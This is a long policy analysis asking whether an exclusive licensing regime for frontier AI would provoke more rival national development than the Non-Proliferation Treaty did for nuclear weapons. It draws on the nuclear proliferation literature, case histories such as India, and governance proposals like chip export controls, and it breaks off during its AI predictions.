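# Would shutting states out provoke more rival development in frontier AI than it did in nuclear weapons?

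## What is being compared, and what would count as a stronger effect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train systems at that level. Because these systems might help people make weapons or escape their developers' control, some researchers want governments to decide jointly who may build them. In the strictest version, which this report calls an exclusive licensing regime, only a few approved states or firms could develop frontier AI. An excluded state is one that the regime does not allow to develop frontier AI, whether or not it may still use what others build.

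The obvious precedent for shutting states out of frontier AI is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons and all other members forgo them. "Proliferation" is the spread of a capability to states that did not have it. Scholars of AI often draw on this history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to it for lessons. A common objection to an exclusive regime for AI is that excluded states would start building their own. Whether that reaction would be stronger or weaker than it was for nuclear weapons depends first on what each regime takes away from a state, and on what "stronger" means.

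### The two tiers of the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides states into two tiers by date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The text doesn't name these states, but the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds), the United Kingdom, France and China met the test. A state that explodes its first device after that date can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and must give up any nuclear devices it has.

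Under Article I, the five agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting material from power stations to bombs. It also bars all members from supplying those states with fissionable material, or the equipment to produce it, outside these safeguards.

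In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got promises. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help them with it commit to doing so. Under Article VI, every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, commits to negotiating in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

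Article V is the closest thing in the treaty to what AI researchers propose for excluded states. Its drafters thought nuclear explosions might have peaceful uses, so members promised that non-nuclear-weapon states would share in any benefits and would be charged as little as possible for the explosive devices, with nothing added for research and development. A state could have used a nuclear explosion without controlling the device. The AI counterpart is licensed access, which is permission to use a frontier system that someone else built and controls.

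States also joined the NPT by consent, and they can leave under Article X by giving three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have put their supreme interests at risk. Leaving is harder than these terms suggest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of North Korea, whose withdrawal the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

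### What an exclusive regime for AI might look like

No regime of this kind exists for AI, so the comparison has to rest on proposals. The one that follows the NPT most closely is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge (2024). It proposes an international AI agency that would set safeguards for frontier development and check which states comply. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the agency's findings, much as Article III of the NPT does for the IAEA's. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could buy them again.

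The ban would be narrow, covering less than 1% of high-end chips by Belfield's estimate. A state that stocked up beforehand would still soon fall behind, because each generation of chips goes out of date within months or a few years. The ban would also need very few participants, because a handful of states, all of them American allies, make the chips and the machines that produce them. The agreement could therefore shut out a country that had never signed it. Article III of the NPT similarly affects non-members, because it forbids members to supply nuclear goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. But nuclear goods have more sellers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, compared with one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips.

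Belfield acknowledged that a chip ban encourages smuggling, research into training methods that need fewer chips, and domestic chip industries. He said it also invites the old complaint against the NPT, that it unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. He named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent the ban.

The other proposal is modelled on aviation and shipping. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, against minimum standards of oversight. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Regulators in each certified state would license large training runs,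 the firms that carry them out, and big data centres. Trager and colleagues gave example thresholds of 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for a training run and 1,000 chips for a data centre. The training threshold was low even in 2023, since Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, at about twenty times that figure, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time.

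The proposals by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues would sort states by how they regulate, whereas the NPT sorts them by what they had done by a certain date. An outsider could therefore comply instead of defying the rules or going without. There is some evidence that states choose to comply rather than push back. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering and lists the countries whose controls are weak. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is weak evidence for AI, though, because a state gives up much less by policing its banks than it would by leaving frontier AI to others.

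A conditional regime can also become exclusive if only a few states can meet the standards or if politics decides who passes. Belfield thought it more likely than not that his agency would consist of American allies, without China. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an exclusive regime called "NPT+", in which a club of major powers keeps the technology, agrees on norms for its use, and compensates everyone else, for instance by letting them send requests to models that run on the club's own computers. They expect this arrangement to erode because excluded states would protest at the economic cost and firms inside the club would want to sell to them. Hatz's review also covers a milder design, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which combines a restriction on inputs with a commitment to share the benefits of AI broadly.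 She criticizes such clubs because they risk deepening the divide between advanced states and the rest.

Finke considers a different case from shutting states out. In it, the members of NATO and China agree to cap the computing power that any of them may use to train a model, while some weaker states stay outside the agreement. A state outside the cap might well race to catch up, but it would be responding to the leaders slowing down rather than to being excluded.

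### Building AI and using it

A regime can bar a state from developing frontier AI, from using it, or from both. Development and use are easier to separate for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less, so, as Trager and colleagues point out, many states could use even the most advanced systems if they had access to the trained models. A state with no frontier programme might rent access from a foreign company, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own hardware.

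The proposals do not fall neatly on one side of this line. Belfield's chip ban targets training, but large-scale use needs the same chips, so a state under the ban would also struggle to run powerful models at home. It could still use models on foreign servers unless someone blocked that access separately. Under the import rule proposed by Trager and colleagues, a state outside could build an AI industry and use its products, but could not sell them in the largest markets.

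The nuclear record is mainly evidence about exclusion from building. The NPT took away the right to build weapons but promised civilian nuclear energy to all, so its members' behaviour shows how states respond when they lose the first and keep the second. States could not rent nuclear weapons as they can rent access to AI, but a non-nuclear state could have an ally's promise to defend it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues count such guarantees among the reasons the regime worked. For AI, the evidence on exclusion from building comes from controls on chips, and the evidence on exclusion from use comes from cases in which a foreign provider withdraws a service or threatens to. Anger at the loss of a service therefore does not prove that states will reject limits on training. The distinction is important to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who expect countries to be loath to tolerate restrictions if they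 cannot enjoy the benefits of AI without also receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs.

### Provocation, denial and the decision to build

The exclusion effect is the difference between how much AI development excluded states undertake under an exclusive regime and how much they would have undertaken without it. Many states would pursue AI of their own either way, so counting the national programmes that start after a regime begins would overstate the effect. Comparing excluded states with licensed ones would not work either, because the licensed states got their licences by being ahead. The same caution applies to asking whether the NPT drove any state towards a bomb.

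Shutting states out affects rival development in two opposing ways. It makes states want their own capability more (provocation), but it also makes that capability harder to build, by withholding inputs or threatening penalties (denial). Evidence that excluded governments are angry or announcing plans bears only on provocation. A regime could provoke states strongly and still end with fewer programmes than there would have been without it.

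A simple rule puts both parts on one scale. Let B be the value to a state of having its own capability, and A the value of its best alternative, meaning the best it can have without building: licensed access, an open-weight model or an ally's guarantee. Let C be the cost of building, q the chance that others penalise the state for it, and S the size of the penalty. The state builds when

B − A > C + qS

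The left side is what the state gains by building, beyond what it could have had anyway. The right side is what it must expect to lose by building. Exclusion lowers A (provocation) and raises C and qS (denial). It might also raise B, if membership of a closed club became a mark of rank. A closed export market, as in the scheme of Trager and colleagues, can be counted in S as a near-certain penalty.

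The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the rule behaves. B is 100 in every row.

| Situation | A | C | qS | B − A | C + qS | Builds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusive regime | 80 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Shut out, inputs still on sale | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| Shut out, inputs withheld, penalties threatened | 30 | 65 | 15 | 70 | 80 | No |
| As above, but the threat of penalties lapses | 30 | 65 | 0 | 70 | 65 | Yes |
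| Barred from building, licensed access kept | 80 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 80 | No |

If this state has good access to other people's AI, building its own would cost 40 and gain it only 20, so it doesn't build. If it is shut out, the gain rises to 70 and it builds. Once the club also withholds inputs and threatens penalties, the cost rises to 80 and it doesn't build.

In the third row the state does not build, but it would not have built without the regime either. It used to be 20 points short of building and is now only 10 short. Exclusion has prevented nothing, and a modest change could lead the state to build. In the fourth row the penalties lose credibility, perhaps because the club's members have quarrelled, and the state builds even though its inputs still cost far more than they did at the start. An exclusive regime that the club enforces for a while and then neglects can thus produce more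 proliferation than no regime.

The regime is safest in the last row, which combines denial with access. A second state, for which building initially costs only 15, shows how the regime can prevent development. With no regime, the state builds because its gain of 20 exceeds that cost. If the club raises the cost by 25 and adds an expected penalty of 15, as before, but leaves the state's access alone, the total cost is 55 and the state doesn't build. If the club also cuts the state's access to 30, the gain from building rises to 70 and the state builds. In this arithmetic, the club needs one more point of denial to offset each point of access it takes away.

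The rule simplifies a lot. Ministries, armies and firms will put different values on B. The value of A depends on trust, because access that a foreign company may cut off next year is worth less than the same access without that risk. Besides building or abstaining, a state can settle for latency, the ability to build quickly without having built yet, by training engineers and putting up data centres that it uses for something else. Still, the rule implies that a comparison with nuclear weapons must establish how far exclusion lowers the best alternative in each case and how far the club can raise the cost and the penalties.

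### Four meanings of "stronger"

The claim that exclusion provokes more rival development in AI than in nuclear weapons could mean simply that more states would try. That number depends heavily on how many states are capable of trying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exclusion leads 10 of 100 capable states to start an AI programme and led 5 of 20 capable states to start a nuclear one. AI has more new programmes, but the chance that exclusion leads any one capable state to start a programme is 10% for AI and was 25% for nuclear weapons. Measured by how strongly the average capable state reacts, the nuclear effect is larger. The count is more useful to someone worried about the total number of AI projects, while a diplomat dealing with one government would need the chance.

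Neither figure shows how far the programmes get. A nuclear programme has a fairly clear goal, a working weapon, and an old design still works, whereas the AI frontier keeps moving. An excluded state might spend heavily for years and end up further behind than when it began, particularly if Belfield is right that losing access to new chips soon leaves a developer unable to compete. Ten programmes that stall well short of the frontier could therefore matter less than one that reaches it.

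The comparison also depends on how dangerous each programme is. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a tenth nuclear power upsets the balance between states much less than the first one did, so even with nuclear weapons, the risk added by one more programme varies. In AI, they worry that a state with little computing power and serious security fears may skimp on safety to keep up, making it less likely to pay what they call a "safety tax". They therefore think a regime that reduces access without fully cutting it off can do more harm than good. A chip ban might reduce the number of rival programmes from eight to three and keep all three behind the frontier, but still leave the world worse off if those three were the most willing to neglect safety.

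## How far exclusion drove the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons spread to far fewer states than governments expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear weapons grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk magazine that Kennedy drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) never built one.

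Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Only four states have built their first since the NPT opened for signature in 1968: India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its six. The treaty could therefore have led at most four states to build nuclear weapons by shutting them out. The actual number depends on why each of the four built them. To judge whether the treaty prevented more bombs than it provoked, we would also need to know what the states that held back would have done without it.

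### Where resentment fits among the motives

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compared three explanations, which he loosely called models. Resentment of exclusion plays a different role in each.

In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to meet a military threat, above all a rival's nuclear weapons, that they can't meet in another way. Strong states build their own deterrent, while weak ones look for a nuclear-armed ally. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but because its neighbours would respond by building bombs too, it will settle for a region where nobody has them. The NPT makes that easier by giving members more confidence that their neighbours are also abstaining, or at least that they will get some warning if a neighbour starts to build a bomb. A state that reasons this way doesn't care whether the treaty is fair.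 Exclusion would push it to seek a bomb only if it were left under threat with neither a bomb nor a protector.

South Africa looks like such a case, but its work on nuclear explosives began before the threat that its president later cited to explain it. F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent because Cuban forces were building up in Angola from 1975 and South Africa, being isolated, could not count on outside help. Sagan points out that South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and that the prime minister approved a small number of devices in 1974. Officials in the programme also said that nobody had consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

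Sagan's second model, domestic politics, accounts for these details better. A bomb benefits scientists who want money and prestige for their laboratories, officers who would command the weapons, and politicians who expect to gain votes. In South Africa, the nuclear and mining industries promoted nuclear explosives that they hoped to use in mines. Such lobbies can cite a treaty's unfairness when they argue with the finance ministry, and this can help them win. But a country without a strong lobby is unlikely to build a bomb just because it resents a treaty.

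Argentina and Brazil both resented the NPT and had domestic lobbies for nuclear programmes. Many non-nuclear states denounced the treaty as discriminatory when it was new, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Both countries stayed out of it, and in the 1970s they started programmes that could eventually have produced weapons. In 1990 they jointly declared that they would abandon these programmes, though the treaty was no more equal by then and their complaint against it remained. Sagan finds no large fall in the threats the two countries faced, and Argentina had even lost a war to a nuclear power, Britain, in 1982. The big change was in domestic politics. Civilian governments had come in with the support of banks and exporters, who wanted open access to foreign markets and saw little point in paying for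 the atomic bureaucracy.

Resentment matters most in the norms model, in which states build or abstain because of what having the bomb would mean for their standing. Sagan's main example is France, whose bomb is usually explained by doubt that the United States would keep its promise to defend it once the Soviet Union could strike back at American cities. But seven other European states that could have built a bomb, among them West Germany, Italy and Sweden, had similar reasons for doubt and did not build. France also began secret weapons research in December 1954, almost two years before the Suez crisis that supposedly convinced it. De Gaulle told President Eisenhower in 1959 that NATO denied France a share in decisions and that France would arm itself to make its policy independent. His complaint was about exclusion from an alliance's decisions, and it came nine years before the NPT existed.

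By the 1990s the NPT had changed how having nuclear weapons affected a state's standing. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, yet in November 1994 the parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons would do more for the country's standing than keeping them, since the other recent candidates for nuclear status were North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The United States and its allies also warned of serious economic consequences if Ukraine kept the weapons, and offered money for dismantling them. Sagan thinks the treaty made both the threats and the payments easier, because governments could coordinate their threats around a shared rule and Ukrainians could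 take the money as help in keeping an international commitment instead of as payment for their arsenal.

In terms of the rule for building, the NPT raised the expected penalty for Ukraine and lowered B, the value of having the bomb. Ukraine's experience suggests that membership in a closed club is less likely to confer prestige once most respectable states have agreed to stay out. Sagan admits that nobody can know what Ukraine would have done without the treaty, and the economic pressure was so heavy that it is hard to say how much prestige contributed.

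Nearly thirty years later, Farago (2025) compared several of these histories again in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and concluded that neither alternative can replace the security model, because security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and norms. If Farago is right, resentment explains even less on its own. The disagreement is hard to settle from cases alone. Sagan complains that scholars see a decision to build weapons and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it, and anyone looking for resentment can make the same mistake.

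### What the statistics can separate

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Singh and Way looked for statistical patterns across many states and years. Their data set distinguishes three stages on the way to a weapon. PNNL, an American national laboratory that used this classification to check its own forecasting model, lists them as exploring, pursuing and acquiring, with "not interested" as the starting point. Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state enters a stage in a given year if it has not done so before. They found that proliferation was associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy.

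Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, separated having a weapons programme from having a weapon, since states have in practice needed a programme to get a weapon. Their 2007 article linked the decision to start a programme to security concerns and technical capability. They also reported that NPT members were less likely to start one, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the world as a whole.

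Those two results can both be true, because comparing members with non-members does not measure the effect of exclusion. The states that refused to join were also shut out of the nuclear club. If the treaty angered them into building weapons, the gap between members and non-members would widen, and the treaty would look more effective than it was.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that without the treaty, each of 100 states has a 3% chance of starting a programme in any year, an average of three new programmes a year. The treaty cuts the chance to 1% for states that join and raises it to 6% for states that refuse. If 90 states join, the average falls to 1.5 new programmes a year. If only 40 join, it rises to 4. A researcher comparing members with non-members would find the same six-to-one ratio in both cases, although the treaty halves the number of new programmes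 in the first and increases it in the second. The real NPT is much closer to the first case, as it had 91 members by 1975 and nearly every state belongs today.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restrained only some of its members, so their good record overstates its effect. Supporters of the treaty often point to that record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. But governments chose whether to join, and many had no interest in the bomb. Membership brought them help with civilian nuclear energy, and they gave up nothing they wanted. Others wanted the bomb but joined under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming outcasts, and inspections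 and threats of sanctions then kept them from building it. In still others, a government joined and a more ambitious successor regretted it. These states look alike from the outside, because a government that wants the bomb has every reason to behave like one that doesn't, so the record alone doesn't show which of them the treaty restrained.

Researchers cannot rerun history without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or assign membership at random, so CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that the treaty's causal effect may be impossible to identify from statistics. Of the 13 quantitative studies it lists, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It classes none as showing clearly more proliferation among members, which is some evidence that the treaty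 did not strongly provoke states that had accepted its rules.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT. Each observation covered one state in one year, and they paired observations of members with similar observations of non-members. Among these pairs, CSIS reports, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. The matching is only as good as the measures behind it, and a government that secretly wanted the bomb would probably hide that from researchers. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks indicate that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result, but smaller ones could still shrink it considerably.

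Penalties raise a second selection problem, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction. Leaders who expect sanctions may never start a programme, so sanctions mostly fall on the leaders who are hardest to deter. Studies of imposed sanctions alone would miss much of what denial achieves, because a programme that never began leaves little trace. Reviewers of Miller's book on American non-proliferation policy, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, credited him with taking this into account.

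Denial may also backfire. Statistical work on both the start and the abandonment of programmes found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. A likely reason is that a state that expects trouble restarting has more cause to keep its programme.

All these numbers rest on thin data. Few states have ever built the bomb, governments hide their work on it, and researchers disagree about when some programmes began. CSIS warns that recoding a small number of events can change a study's main finding. A 2016 study re-examined 31 variables that earlier scholars had treated as significant causes. It tested whether each variable still mattered when the other variables in the equation changed, and whether models fitted to one part of the data could predict the rest. Only a minority explained the historical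 pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. Resentment does not stand out as a cause in this research, but hardly anyone has measured it.

### India

India is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that exclusion had little effect. It refused to sign the NPT and objected to it on principle from the start. The treaty's cut-off date allowed China, which had tested in 1964, to count as a nuclear-weapon state but excluded India. India complained that the treaty put firm duties on states without nuclear weapons and only loose ones on states with them, and that it reserved even peaceful nuclear explosions for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India exploded a device in 1974 and openly tested weapons in May 1998.

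A few months after India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended them in the *Foreign Affairs* article "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that India had campaigned for worldwide disarmament for decades, but NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and so made permanent a division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that might have been temporary. He added that most of the industrial world relied on nuclear deterrence, through its own weapons or an ally's, while India lay between China and Pakistan without such protection. If deterrence worked for the West, Singh saw no reason why it should not work for India. In his view, the world could either disarm everyone or accept that India had the same right to security as the five nuclear states recognized by the treaty.

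Singh's essay complains about both India's rank and how well it was protected. The second complaint would make sense in the security model, because India's best alternative to nuclear weapons was poor, though partly by India's own choice. Sagan describes how, after China's nuclear test in 1964, Indian officials rejected bilateral guarantees because they conflicted with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible.

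China's 1964 nuclear test is the obvious rival explanation for the Indian bomb, but India took ten years to follow it with a test of its own. After losing a border war to China in 1962, India might have started a crash programme out of fear, and American intelligence estimated in 1963 that it could test within four or five years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of the cost, which estimates put at $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly promised a device within 18 months and 50 bombs for under $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Shastri compromised by approving secret work that would allow India to set off a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed even that and stopped the preparations.

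The scientists who wanted a bomb regained their influence only after Sarabhai died in 1971, and they persuaded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to approve a nuclear test. Sagan thinks she had domestic reasons. In early 1974 India was in a severe recession, riots had broken out in several regions, and her support had fallen to a record low. She made the decision with a handful of advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the test, and 90% of the literate adults who had heard of it said they were personally proud of it. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of her motives. Gandhi denied that domestic politics had influenced her, though she also said the test would have been useful for elections.

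Exclusion by the NPT explains very little of India's pursuit of nuclear explosives. Shastri approved the first explosives work before the treaty existed, and that work was stopped around the time India was refusing to sign. Indians' pride in the 1974 test shows that prestige mattered, but not that they resented the treaty. At most, a fairer treaty might have helped Indian opponents of the bomb, some of whom wanted India to join.

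The case that exclusion drove India to test is stronger for 1998. The NPT was extended permanently in 1995, and a 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests could not enter into force until India ratified it. Indian leaders could reasonably expect the penalty for testing to rise. Under the rule for building, a state that expects the penalty S to be larger next year has a reason to act this year, so tightening a regime slowly can speed up the programmes it is meant to stop. India's grievance over its exclusion also gave it an argument that other developing countries understood.

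Other causes also contributed to the 1998 tests. Vajpayee's party had promised nuclear weapons in its election manifesto, and his government tested them within two months of taking office. After the first explosions, Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton and cited the threats from China and Pakistan. India also already had most of what it needed, so the tests made a latent arsenal open. Estimates that Sagan collected in 1996 suggested that India could deploy between 25 and 105 weapons at short notice.

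Ending India's exclusion also seems unlikely to have left it without a bomb. If the NPT had accepted India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state, India would have had nuclear weapons with permission. Only disarmament by the five existing nuclear-weapon states would have both answered India's complaint and kept it unarmed. On this evidence, exclusion probably affected when India tested openly, and certainly how it justified the tests, more than whether it acquired the capability.

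Other motives better explain the other states that critics of the NPT might name. Pakistan sped up its programme to match India, which had defeated it in war in 1971 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Israel secretly built its bomb in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature, and Sagan considers Israel perhaps the best example of a state that built nuclear weapons in response to conventional military threats. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a weapon, which fits a government that wanted a deterrent or a means of coercion at least as well as one that resented its lower status under the treaty. The treaty did not satisfy Iran, but Iran remained a member while it pursued a secret weapons programme under cover of civilian nuclear work.

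### The unkept promise to disarm

Only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (2020) describes relatively little progress on disarmament since the treaty was signed, and the resulting speculation that the treaty might collapse. If being shut out had caused strong resentment, that resentment should have grown as the nuclear powers failed to keep their disarmament commitments, and more states should have left.

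The effect we expect from a broken promise to disarm depends on why we think states abstain from nuclear weapons. Sagan explains that in the security model it should hardly matter, since the United States keeping its missiles does not make a state's neighbours more dangerous. In the domestic model, the broken promise weakens opponents of the bomb, because its supporters can answer that the great powers plainly still find nuclear weapons useful. In the norms model, it damages the norm itself by suggesting that making nuclear threats is part of being a great power.

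The disarmament promise changed American policy in at least one clear case. In January 1995 the Clinton administration gave up its demand for a clause that would have let states leave a test-ban treaty after ten years. The Pentagon wanted the clause, but senior officials dropped it because they had come to believe that non-nuclear members of the NPT saw it as a breach of that promise, and that it might endanger the effort to make the NPT permanent. Excluded states therefore gained some bargaining power from their anger, and they used it to improve the terms of a treaty that they went on obeying.

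In a 2012 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf traced several routes by which progress on disarmament could strengthen non-proliferation. He concluded that the link was probably real but modest, and that other influences on a state's decision were usually stronger. A disappointed government can also do much that falls short of building a bomb, such as resisting tougher inspections or refusing to vote for sanctions. These actions would weaken denial without adding a new programme at first, so they would not show up in a count of nuclear-armed states.

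### Consent or enforcement

Few states defected, perhaps because most found the bargain acceptable. In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman instead described the regime as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each superpower restrained its own allies in return for the other doing the same. On this account, the promises made to other states mattered less than the difficulty a state seeking the bomb would have in playing one superpower off against the other.

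Much of the history fits this explanation. Robichaud describes in Asterisk a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow in the 1960s, when both expected a wave of proliferation. After India's test in 1974, the United States repeated its guarantees to European and Asian allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Exporting countries tightened their controls, and later the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud thinks a worldwide norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more. The two explanations overlap, since Sagan also holds that the norm could not have formed without the support of the most powerful states.

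If enforcement was the main reason more states didn't build nuclear weapons, their quiet acceptance of the NPT is weak evidence that exclusion failed to provoke them. Some governments may have resented it a great deal and judged that a bomb was not worth the trouble. The low number of nuclear-armed states would then depend on the great powers continuing to cooperate. Security guarantees complicate this further, because they gave the allies best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, a defence against nuclear attack even though they had lost the right to a bomb of their own. Some states were willing to use force against countries without such protection, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

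The collusion argument also makes it harder to tell how much difference the NPT made. The superpowers already wanted to restrain their allies, and without the treaty they might have done so through private bargains. In that case, some of what supporters credit to the treaty would have happened anyway.

### A bounded estimate

Exclusion could have provoked at most four states into acquiring nuclear weapons, and three of them had other motives or circumstances that explain their programmes. Pakistan was responding to India, South Africa had its nuclear industry and its isolation, and North Korea had its own security and coercive aims. In India's case, exclusion more plausibly hastened the open tests of 1998 than created the capability. A reasonable range is zero to one additional nuclear-armed state, with zero more likely. Counting failed programmes might add a little to the effect of exclusion.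 Argentina and Brazil resented the treaty and ran programmes outside it, though neither needed the treaty as a reason to start.

On the other side, the NPT and the pressure around it kept somewhere between zero and several states from building bombs. The low end is right if nearly all the states that joined would have abstained anyway. McNamara's forecast gives a rough high end, since four of his eight candidates never built a bomb, but forecasters then tended to assume that any state able to build one would. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimates suggest a sizeable restraining effect, though the true effect could be much smaller because of the selection problem.

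On balance, the effect of excluding states from nuclear weapons ranged from about one extra nuclear-armed state to several fewer, and the evidence favours fewer. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate applies only to exclusion as it was practised, when nearly every state was offered civilian nuclear energy and many of the states most able to build a bomb had an ally's protection. A treaty that barred the same states from the bomb without offering either would have provoked more of them to develop one, but the historical record cannot show how many.

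## Three predictions for frontier AI

Exclusion probably led no more than one state to build a nuclear bomb, so even two AI programmes caused by exclusion would be a stronger reaction. Because the nuclear count could hardly be lower, anyone who predicts a weaker reaction in AI has to mean that a smaller share of capable states would react, or that an AI regime would prevent more programmes than the NPT did.

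The predictions differ mostly over which term in the rule for building would matter most. The provocation view is that exclusion would drive more rival development than it did with nuclear weapons, because far more people want AI and a state that rents it can lose access to it. The access view is that exclusion would drive less, because states can get most of AI's benefits without building it. The resources view is that exclusion would change little in either direction, because money, electricity and existing ambitions determine who builds.

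### The provocation view

Part of the case is economic. Nuclear explosives never had a profitable civilian use, so states had to set out to build them, and hardly anyone outside government could profit from them. A frontier AI system could be useful in almost any industry, and private companies already build such systems to make money. On this view, a ban on AI would work less like a ban on bombs than a ban on drugs, which reach buyers even inside prisons. Closing one route would still leave a profit for anyone who found another.

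The profits would also change politics inside an excluded state. Business interests helped to end the nuclear programmes in Argentina and Brazil, but they might lobby for developing frontier AI. A government that wanted to obey the regime would then have to resist its own technology firms as well as its generals.

Nuclear inspectors also had a fairly clear line to watch between civilian and military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. On that basis, the United States pursues energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, supplying fuel to partners that agree not to enrich. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, where a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

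An AI regime would therefore have to set its limit at some chosen amount of computing power, and a state could lawfully build right up to it. As chips and training methods improve, an ordinary data centre would come closer to what a frontier developer once needed. A state could acquire latency, the ability to build quickly, through the data centres that serve its banks and hospitals, without deciding to seek it. Running those services does not give a state a stock of enriched uranium.

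The great powers are also in a different position with AI than they were with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states already had the bomb when they shut other states out, so the NPT didn't require them to give up anything they valued. Nobody yet has the AI systems that worry treaty supporters most. In work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make America's lead permanent. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep others out. If the leading AI powers haven't reached that point, they may fail to agree on a regime or to enforce it together, and excluded states would have less to fear from defying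 it.

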